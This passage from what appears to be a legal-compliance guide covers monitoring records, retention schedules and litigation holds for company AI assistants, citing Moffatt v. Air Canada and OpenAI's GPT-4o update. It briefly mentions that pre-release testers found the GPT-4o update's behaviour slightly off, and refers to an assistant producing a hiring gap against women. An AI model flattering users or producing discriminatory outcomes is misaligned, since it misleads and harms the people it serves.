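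Monitoring records also show who knew about a problem and when. In the personnel-file example, a chart would have raised an alarm in week 4. If the log shows that an administrator opened the alarm that week and nobody acted until week 8, the company cannot call the last four weeks an undetected accident. In its own account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that testers had said before release that the behaviour felt slightly off, which is the sort of fact a claimant would look for.

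A company without alarms can still be found negligent, because a court can ask what it should have known, and a company that never tested its assistant has a poor answer. Leaving an alarm unanswered adds to the company's legal exposure, so running six tests that someone will follow up is better than running sixty whose results nobody reads. Each alarm needs a short, factual note of what the investigator found and decided, even if the decision was to do nothing. A note such as "Refusals rose from 3% to 7%; cause unknown; fresh sample ordered" will look better in court than a chat message speculating that the assistant is breaking the law. Legal privilege can protect a request for a lawyer's advice about a test, but not the test results themselves, even if they are sent to the lawyer.

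### How much to keep, and for how long

*Moffatt* also shows a risk of keeping logs only briefly. Moffatt sent Air Canada the screenshot on 5 February 2023, 86 days after the conversation. A company that deleted all chats after 30 days would by then have had no copy. If it had kept a keyed hash of each answer, as described for access logs, it could have confirmed a complete transcript, but not a partial screenshot like the one Moffatt supplied.

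Keeping every conversation for years would solve this problem and create a larger one, since a thief or an opposing lawyer could then obtain them all. Most questions about drift do not need the conversations. A chart of weekly refusals, the history of the system prompt and the scores on invented test questions contain little or no personal data, and they show when the system changed. The company can therefore keep different records for different periods:

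| Record | Personal data | Reasonable period |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and answers on invented test questions, endpoint checks | None | Until claims are out of time, often several years |
| History of models, prompts, permissions and public promises | Names of the people who approved changes | The same |
| Weekly counts by topic and version | None, unless a group is very small | The same |
| Access log with user codes and passage numbers | Yes | About a year, with the key to the codes held elsewhere |
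| Full conversations | Yes, often sensitive | About 90 days, then only those in dispute |
| Files on incidents and complaints | Yes | Until the dispute is over |

These retention periods are judgements, and any statutory minimum takes precedence. Keeping conversations for ninety days would have covered Moffatt's complaint with four days to spare, but it would not cover a customer who complains after a year. A business whose customers make expensive or hard-to-reverse decisions should keep conversations longer. An employer whose internal assistant answers questions about leave can probably delete them sooner.

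This scheme works poorly for discrimination claims. Counts by group and model version would reveal the gap in the hiring example, but an expert witness will need individual records to check whether the rejected women had weaker qualifications. For decisions about jobs or credit, the company has to keep those records and rely on restricting access to them. Only a few named people should be able to open them, each for a stated reason, and the system should log each access.

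In US federal courts, a party must stop deleting relevant records once it reasonably expects litigation. If it fails to take reasonable steps to preserve them and they are lost for good, the court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If it deleted them to keep them from the other side, the court can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable. Routine deletion under a written schedule is normally lawful before litigation is expected, but adopting the schedule the week after a serious alarm would look like concealment.

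A company should therefore be able to freeze the records of one user, one topic or one model version while the rest expire as usual. OpenAI and the news organisations eventually agreed to a similar approach for new chats, preserving only those from selected accounts. A company that can offer a narrow freeze at the start has a better chance of avoiding an order to keep everything.
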